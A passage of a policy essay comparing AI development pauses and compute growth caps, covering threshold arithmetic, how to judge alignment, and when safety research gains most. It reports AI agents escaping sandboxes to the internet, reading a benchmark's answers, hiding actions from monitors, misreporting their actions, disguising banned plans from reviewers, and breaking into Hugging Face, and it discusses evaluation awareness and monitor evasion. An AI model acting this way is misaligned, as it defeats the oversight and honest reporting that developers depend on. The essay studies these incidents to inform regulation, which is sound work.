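If the ceiling is set far below the frontier, efficiency gains take longer to make up the difference. Under the MIRI limit, a developer would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match Grok 4, which would take between five and six years if methods improve threefold a year. Under the American bill's limit, the gain needed is 50-fold, which would take about three and a half years. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, those periods shrink to about three and a half years and a little over two. After that, a developer could legally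 pass the old frontier.

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling as fast as methods improve. The table shows how the ceiling would fall if methods improved threefold each year.

| Years after the start | MIRI draft | American bill | Aguirre's training ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
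| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² |

After a little over four years, the MIRI limit would fall to 10²², and the draft currently requires no monitoring below that level. After ten years, a single H100 running at half its peak speed could exceed the limit in under ten hours. Inspectors could not watch every computer that powerful, and Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to try.

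This is their main reason for banning some research. If the ban nearly stopped algorithmic progress, the ceiling could stay near its starting value. They also want to prevent sudden jumps and cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. A comparable discovery during the pause could undo nearly two years of reductions at once, perhaps with little warning.

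Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold quickly. In the MIRI draft, the director-general of a technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a decision. This veto protects both countries from an overzealous official, but it also means either could let an emergency limit expire.

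Under the American bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and could raise or lower it. A secretary who raised it by 58 per cent a year would turn the pause into Nardo's growth cap without a vote in Congress. Aguirre accepts that his ceilings may have to come down as algorithms improve. He also thinks compute could become largely irrelevant as a measure of danger, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

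### The case for a halt

The simplest argument for a halt is that it sets a clear limit. Any training run above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, whoever carried it out and whatever its purpose. Aguirre wants hard limits for this reason, since governments have to verify them and rivals have to trust them. A growth cap is just as precise on any given day, but people would have to look up the current figure, and developers could always expect a higher one. The advantage of a halt is smaller than it first appears, though, because the limit would have to be lowered every year unless the research ban worked.

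The argument about risk is stronger. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. If so, any annual increase under a growth cap could produce one. Stopping early also makes control easier. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control everyone who ran a copy as well as everyone who trained a new one. That would require much more intrusive monitoring.

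A pause would not remove the danger from models that already exist. People could still misuse them, connect them to better tools or find abilities their developers had missed. This matters little to someone who thinks the main danger comes from the next few generations of models, but someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous would want limits on running them, as Aguirre does.

A conditional pause also shifts the burden of proof. Under a growth cap, a developer may build a larger model next year without showing anything about safety, and anyone who wants to stop it has to demonstrate the danger. Under a pause with a scientific or risk-based condition, development stays illegal until someone makes the case for restarting it. Aguirre would put that burden on developers, who would have to make safety cases to obtain licences and could also use them to escape the strictest liability.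 The MIRI draft goes further and would treat any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

The comparison with other industries is limited because nobody knows which tests would be sufficient for superintelligence. An aircraft manufacturer knows roughly which tests a new design must pass, and engineers have passed them before. Putting the burden of proof on AI developers might encourage them to work out what those tests are, but until they do, requiring proof is effectively a ban.

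### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

An indefinite pause might never end, even if resuming development became safer than staying paused. A few respected researchers can prevent a scientific consensus by disagreeing, and a cautious official can always ask for one more study. Officials would have a reason to delay, because they would be blamed if development they approved led to disaster, but hardly anyone would blame them for a medicine that went undiscovered. Under the MIRI draft, the country that was behind in AI would also have a reason to withhold its consent to ending the halt, since the halt would keep its rival from pulling further ahead.

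Sanders has also sponsored a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which only a new law that expressly ends the moratorium could lift it, so the moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing or could not agree. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, the department's own work could end the development pause. Congress would have to act again only to end the separate ban on superintelligence, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

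Supporters of a long halt can reply that people could still decide to build superintelligence after a pause, but might not be able to reverse that decision if it escaped human control. Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades, and that leaders can shorten, to one that expires too soon. They also worry that the agreement could collapse before anyone has solved the problem. People would give up less during a pause than under a total ban on AI, because they would keep existing models and researchers could develop narrow systems for particular uses.

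The reply is convincing if the chance of catastrophe is near 10 per cent. If it is a thousand times smaller, the treatments and economic growth that people would lose over several decades matter much more, and someone who dies of a disease that better AI would have helped cure cannot get those years back. The MIRI draft acknowledges that its agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, and asks leaders to weigh the costs and benefits of making it longer or shorter.

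Legislators could reduce the risk of a permanent pause by requiring a vote every few years to renew it. Officials would then have to explain what researchers had learned and what was still missing. But developers could time their lobbying to the vote, and if renewal failed, the pause would end whether or not anyone understood alignment any better.

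## Can anyone measure whether alignment is understood well enough?

Even a renewal vote would need some measure of what researchers had learned. Proposals tend to be much more exact about when a pause should start than about when it should end. For example, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, recommends that a company pause if it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. For a company that used to halve its compute requirements every year, that means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The company would check every two months. To continue, it would need alignment, confinement and monitoring that are together good enough to guarantee that a misaligned AI is not corrupting the development of later models, but the note gives no numerical threshold for this.

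Capability is easier to measure than alignment because a model demonstrates capability by completing a task. Calling a model aligned is a claim about what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and understanding alignment means knowing why it will behave that way. Even capability is getting hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a human, and in May 2026 it said its current tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. It can recognise a model that handles two days' work but can't reliably distinguish it from one that handles two weeks'.

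### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI's pause of September 2026 had a narrow condition for resuming training. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, was searching for information about a blogger as part of its training. OpenAI had meant to keep it off the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found that the service for looking up web addresses could reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question got an answer, the agent sent 18 more. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

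OpenAI permanently stopped training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a second, looser statement, in which the company promises to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider with access could check whether OpenAI had met the first condition, but not the second.

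OpenAI did the testing and decided for itself that the work was sufficient. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and some escaped to the live internet through previously unknown flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

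METR and Redwood Research had each sent a researcher into OpenAI that summer, but for a separate review that ended on 11 August. They found several flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, and that the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A government that used outside reviewers to decide when to end a national pause would have to give them stronger rights.

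The September pause was short because the condition for ending it concerned containment. Engineers can close a gap in a network and test the repair without learning why an agent looked for it. OpenAI said its reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour, so the agent did it despite training against it. The condition for a hold in August was closer to one about alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as delaying its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The company did not say how much evidence would be enough.

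### Tests of behaviour

Most evidence about alignment comes from putting a model in a situation and recording what it does. A bad result is useful even if nobody can explain it. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and expected more failures of this kind.

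Tests that find no failures give only limited evidence that a model is safe. If evaluators run 3,000 varied scenarios and see no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenarios. A model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail on hundreds of them. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the tests.

That assumption fails if a model can tell it is being tested. The agent in the September incident guessed, correctly or not, that its task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult searches, then downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script to look for the answer. A model that recognises a test of honesty could likewise be honest only during the test. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become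 more aware of when developers are evaluating them, and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track this awareness and set thresholds that block a model. That only helps with models whose awareness developers can detect.

Evaluators also can't test for everything. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer points out that the test was not designed to find out whether models would scheme or deceive. The agents attacked because it was a good way to achieve the goal OpenAI had set.

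### Reading a model's workings

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model instead of its behaviour. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea or a plan, then alter one to see whether the behaviour changes as they expect. If they found a mechanism that produces deception, they could watch for it in situations that no test covers. This would be much better evidence of understanding than a high test score. But finding one mechanism doesn't rule out a second, and researchers would have to check that their methods still worked on the next model.

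An easier approach is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors can catch plans this way, as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. But if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to leave it out while behaving no better, so OpenAI advises against showing the reasoning to automated graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which graders saw it by accident. The reviewer mostly agrees with the original analysis, but argues that AI companies need outsiders to check whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

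OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Two months later its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits that developers would cross only after showing their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Pachocki suggests a more concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

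Reliable monitoring is a more modest goal than understanding alignment, and probably easier to test, since an outside team could plant bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. But a monitor can catch a misaligned action without anyone knowing what caused it. Altman and Brockman warn that people could lose control even of an aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also leave open how the limits would be enforced.

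### Predicting failures

If researchers understood alignment, they should be able to predict how a model will fail. At present they can't even predict what a model will be able to do. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the log perplexity of several generations of models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the model's uncertainty fell from a choice among 2.7 equally likely options to a choice among 2.2. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would come with which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

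Pachocki admits another weakness of perplexity in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is, so ever smaller improvements may bring larger jumps in ability. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure. Perplexity could help set the limit in a conditional pause, but it doesn't measure alignment, so it could not be the condition for ending the pause.

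People can also misjudge a warning. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A release condition could require developers to publish forecasts of how often and in what circumstances a model will misbehave, and have an independent body score them. A long record of accurate forecasts would be hard to fake. But during a pause there would be no new frontier models to forecast, so researchers would have to show they can predict how existing models behave in unfamiliar settings.

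### Safety cases and expert agreement

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence and states what the conclusion depends on. In its case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but because OpenAI had written it down, staff could see which part of the argument had failed.

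Long arguments are fragile if every step has to be true. If an argument rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. Developers can improve the odds with safeguards that back each other up. Two independent barriers that each work 95 per cent of the time would both fail once in 400 attempts. OpenAI has since added two blocking controls, either of which would have stopped the September agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the same layered approach from research to public release. But a capable model searching for a way out may defeat both barriers with the same method, in which case the one-in-400 figure would not apply.

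OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A regulator could already use a safety case to find weak points, but would find it much harder to justify ending a pause because a safety case looked complete.

Someone would still have to judge the case, and experts may not agree. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes from a small team whose members work together closely, yet their median dates for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think that slowing development aggressively today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. A worldwide panel would probably disagree more. Even if its members agreed, they could all be making the same mistake,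 so a sensible condition would require experts to judge independently and publish their reasons before seeing one another's answers.

The choice of experts matters too. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a safety standards body by early 2027. If that body decided when a pause could end, the decision would rest with an organization founded by the companies waiting to resume.

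### One per cent a month

A numerical estimate of risk would avoid the vagueness of "understood well enough". The AI Futures Project proposes that the American government appoint several independent assessors and give them employee-level access. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work during a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require it to stay below a maximum for each company.

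The plan includes a worked example, which it stresses is highly uncertain. In the example, developers working at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 per cent chance of takeover. The plan assumes that regulation could cut this chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calculates that, with three frontier companies, each could incur an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

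The arithmetic is right for a period of about that length. If the three risks are independent, the chance of getting through one month without a takeover is 0.99³, or about 97 per cent. The cumulative risk after m months is

1 − 0.99³ᵐ

which reaches 40 per cent after 17 months. Simply adding up the monthly risks would give 51 per cent, which is too high because it counts takeovers that would come after the first. By the same formula, a 75 per cent risk over 18 months is about 2.5 per cent a month for each company, so the example requires companies to cut their monthly risk by about three-fifths.

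| Months at 1 per cent a month | Cumulative risk, one company | Cumulative risk, three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 30% |
| 17 | 16% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 45% | 84% |

But the purpose of the rule is to make the dangerous period longer. The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown in the United States alone could add about a year at most, which would extend the period to 30 months. At 1 per cent a month, the total risk would then be 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, the average monthly risk would have to fall to 0.57 per cent. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on the total as well, or a company could comply every month while the total risk rose above what anyone had agreed to. These totals assume that the companies fail independently. If their methods were so alike that all three failed together or not at all, the total after 17 months would be 16 per cent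 instead of 40.

The authors call their threshold of a 1 per cent risk per month enormously high and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so their threshold is roughly one in 73,000 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit. An aviation failure of this kind could destroy an aircraft, whereas an AI takeover would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone. Still, the authors think companies might find it extremely difficult to get the risk that low, because AI would be changing so fast.

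Aviation engineers can test parts until they break and count failures over millions of flights, but nobody has observed an AI takeover. Assessors would have to estimate the risk by combining guesses about how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is and which safeguards will hold. They might also define takeover differently. The AI Futures Project's possible definitions range from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to the death of more than a billion people. The first could happen long before the second, so two assessors with identical expectations could report very different risks.

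Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk of an AI takeover at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. With equal weights the average is 3.7 per cent, and the company fails. If the government gives the most pessimistic assessor a weight of only 4 per cent and splits the rest equally, the average is about 0.9 per cent, and the company passes. The result therefore depends on the weights, and it would take a long time to learn from experience which weights were right. If three companies each had a true risk of 0.1 per cent a month, the chance of no takeover in 17 months would be 95 per cent. At 1 per cent a month it would be 60 per cent, so 17 months without a takeover would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

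Existing outside assessments don't include a quantitative estimate of risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no such estimate. It also expects companies to pressure assessors, and warns that a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked.

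### If nobody knows, which rule is safer?

The objection that nobody will know when to end a pause also applies to a growth cap, because nobody will know whether the next increase is safe. In either case, a model might recognise that it is being tested, or a safety case might miss something, whether the decision is to end a pause or to train a model with 58 per cent more compute. But judging one limited increase takes less knowledge than judging a return to unrestricted growth, so the two decisions are most alike if the pause would end with one small increase followed by another halt.

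The two rules act differently when the answer is unknown. Under a pause the limit stays where it is, and under a cap it rises. Let q be the chance that the next step causes a catastrophe, C the loss if it does, and D the loss from another year of delay. Leaving aside what people might learn during that year, the step is worth taking only if

q × C < D

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, the break-even risk is 0.1 per cent. When credible estimates of the risk, q, range from 0.01 to 10 per cent, they fall on both sides of that threshold, and the outcome depends on the default policy. Defaulting to a pause could cause years of needless delay, while defaulting to a cap could allow an irreversible step.

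A pause that ends when a model passes a safety test is less cautious than it looks if developers can keep retaking the test. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5 per cent of the time and developers try four times a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass exceeds 50 per cent after three and a half years, even if nobody has learned anything more about alignment. Requiring two passes in a row would delay that point by decades. But if the model had learned to recognise the test, it would pass every time, so the errors would not be independent.

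## Does safety research gain more from slow progress or from a halt?

A delay reduces risk only if researchers learn something while it lasts. A conditional pause would leave them with existing models to study, while a growth cap would also give them stronger ones. The better choice depends on whether today's models already show the failures that matter, and on how far people can trust AI systems to do the research.

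### The case for stronger models

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. A pause in 2023 would have confined this work to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought people could already align pretty well. Belrose treated the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of earlier pause, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. Belrose thought this work achieved very little, and expected a new pause to again let plausible but false ideas survive because nobody could test them.

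A pause might also stop alignment research by accident. Developers made chatbots both safer and more useful by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Regulators who banned capability research would have to decide whether the ban covers that kind of work.

Three years later, the claim that some failures appear only in capable models has held up well. GPT-4 could hardly have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody could have studied that failure in that model.

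Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. The essay calls neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change every number in them, but developers still fail to predict what these models will do. It also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those numbers during training, is almost impossible to trick and would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people. Yet the OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 did something its training had already penalised. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not find a single root cause, and its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

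The argument also depends on when the pause starts. A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, so the years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to what researchers could achieve during it. Belrose's point about feedback supports a slow growth cap at least as well as it supports no rule. Belrose assumes that each new system will be only modestly more powerful than the last, so that people can use well-tested models to help align the next one. Automated AI research might make these steps much larger, and a cap could keep them small.

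### Can AI systems do the research?

Stronger models could also be useful as researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors could help as much with alignment. In a study it presented in April 2026, Anthropic found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

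That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures in other models. These included deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the model's score and tried again. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions.

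Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method had to work on all of them.

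For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They may have made the models worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. Those drops were within the margin of error, so the methods still passed the check on general ability.

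For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. On average, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the humans could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea may be a fairer test. Those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

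In an experiment closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index, and the agents always had a test for whether a fix worked. Nobody has such a test for a system that understands the evaluation better than the people who wrote it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability,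 where feedback is easier to get.

Both sides can cite the study. The agents ran on an existing model and trained much smaller ones, so this work could continue during a pause. Half an hour on one chip is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times below the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. The draft's ban on some research might still apply, though. But a pause in 2023 would have left researchers without Opus 4.8.

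### The case for studying existing models

Supporters of a halt think researchers have barely begun to study the models they already have. A critic of the September 2026 slowdown proposal wrote that hardly any effort had gone into alignment theory. The critic added that if researchers got stuck during a pause, governments could lift it and let capabilities grow slowly. In another discussion, a supporter of a pause expected interpretability alone to produce many results, because the field is young and many easy questions are still open.

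The aircraft analogy, raised under the same September proposal, likens aligning future AI today to making jet airliners safe while people still fly turboprops. A reader replied that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet. Engineers have a collection of hacks that keep most of the planes in the air. Occasionally one crashes without anyone fully understanding why, and outside investigators get only limited access to the wreckage. Those trying to develop a theory of aerodynamics admit that their field is immature.

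The reply is convincing about how little people understand, but it doesn't show that research on current models would carry over to later ones. A theory of lift developed for turboprops would also apply to jets, but a better way to repair propellers might not. A pause would likewise help most if researchers found general explanations of why models behave as they do. Even a long list of fixes for particular 2026 models might be obsolete soon after training resumed.

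Help from AI systems is also hard to trust. In the August study, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, the agent repeated a training run in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was the method reported for any failure. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

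A benchmark can expose a bad fix whatever the agent claims about it, but when people have to judge an argument about how a future system will behave, a capable AI assistant could persuade them of something false. Using many assistants may make this worse, since Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. In the worst case, a misaligned model would align its successor to itself.

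### Faster than exponential

Automated research would also change how fast capability grows if there is no rule. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how with a toy model in which the number of chips never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers AI is twice as cheap to run, so the same chips can hold two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two of them finish it in a month and a half. As long as each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long. All the doubling times together add up to

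2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

so the model reaches infinite efficiency in eight months. Real systems would run into physical limits first. If each doubling needs three times as many papers instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fades.

Growth is exponential only when each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson use r for the number of doublings of software from each doubling of total research, which Tadepalli put at 1.07. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 1.07 and the first doubling again takes a month, each doubling is only about 4 per cent shorter than the last, and the whole explosion takes nearly two years.

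Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think that AI has not yet reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Shortages of data, compute for experiments or human judgement could keep the figure below the threshold.

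A cap on the growth of training compute would do little to stop such an acceleration, because the acceleration comes from better software on the same chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might aim for constant exponential growth in capability instead. In the accelerating version of their toy model, developers could finish the sixth doubling in about two weeks. A cap of one doubling every two months would hold them to about a quarter of that speed, and to a smaller fraction of their uncapped speed at each later doubling. The cap would give people equal time to study each step, but developers would have more and more to gain by breaking it.

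### Early or late?

If AI also speeds up safety research, a month of delay is worth more later. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mentions this as a possible argument against slowing down now. Safety work may go best just before someone builds a dangerous system, in which case developers should get as close as they can and then stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", which accounts for researchers' need to experiment on advanced models.

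The AI Futures Project makes a related criticism of steady slowdowns. If a rule leaves developers a constant percentage of their compute for capability research, most of the added time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the alignment work.

In the invented example below, AI goes through four equal steps in capability, ending with the full automation of AI research. Each step would normally take half as long as the one before. Better AI help lets safety researchers get more done per month in later steps. Each of the four rules adds a total of 24 months.

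| Step | Months without a rule | Safety research a month | Months added by an early halt | By a late halt | By a constant slowdown | By a capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Extra safety research | | | 24 | 240 | 58 | 171 |

The late halt produces ten times as much extra research as the early one. The constant slowdown makes every step 53 per cent longer, so more than half of its delay falls in the first step. The capability cap does much better because it requires each step to last at least 15 months, so it adds delay only when progress would otherwise be faster. The AI Futures Project's criticism therefore applies much more to a constant slowdown, or to a compute cap that lets software accelerate, than to a cap on capability. A capability cap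 would still need a reliable measure of capability.

A late halt also has to start at the right moment. If governments have an even chance of stopping in time, and half of the research done during the halt turns out to be wrong, the expected gain falls from 240 to 60, about what the constant slowdown produces without those discounts. The AI Futures Project gives another reason to slow down early, which is that slower progress at low capability leaves rivals less to take if they can easily steal or distil a company's models.

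One of its proposals would weaken the feedback loop directly by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would have the most effect if AI research was accelerating quickly, and it would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage work on its successor. Another proposal would make companies devote perhaps 5 per cent of their compute to safety research at first, and 25 per cent later, and publish nearly all of the code and results. Companies would then gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, because their competitors would get the results too. This partly addresses Belrose's point that the two kinds of research are hard to separate.

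### Carlsmith on buying time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considered delaying AI development for the sake of alignment research in a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He hopes that AI will do much of the research, since human researchers are few and slow, but the research would still need time. He would rather have developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability than have a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Officials could adjust the standard if an unapproved project was catching up.

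Carlsmith judges how long a delay should last by comparing its benefits with the dangers people face in the meantime. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mostly about future generations.

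Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, the seventh by 0.9 and the eighth by 0.7. Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive today would end the delay after seven years, and someone who used the 0.1 per cent figure would end it after 14. If research made no difference, even a one-year delay would be wasted, however high the risk. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

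His doubts are mostly about enforcement between countries. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years. He thinks a large coalition could keep compute limits effective for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

Developers would also have to share secrets to get each new step approved. A national regulator can keep a company's safety case from competitors, but an international body might employ people loyal to rival governments, so a country would expect its methods to leak and speed up hidden projects elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for the staged approach Carlsmith prefers than for a plain halt, which requires no approvals while it lasts.

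He is most worried that restraint could concentrate power. A single international project or one dominant country might come to control the most capable AI. Democracies that slowed down could also lose ground to authoritarian states.

Carlsmith, however, gives an example in which rivals need not race. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the other country does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have reason to rush too. But if it is waiting, rushing raises your own risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so both countries may prefer to wait.

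### How hard is alignment?

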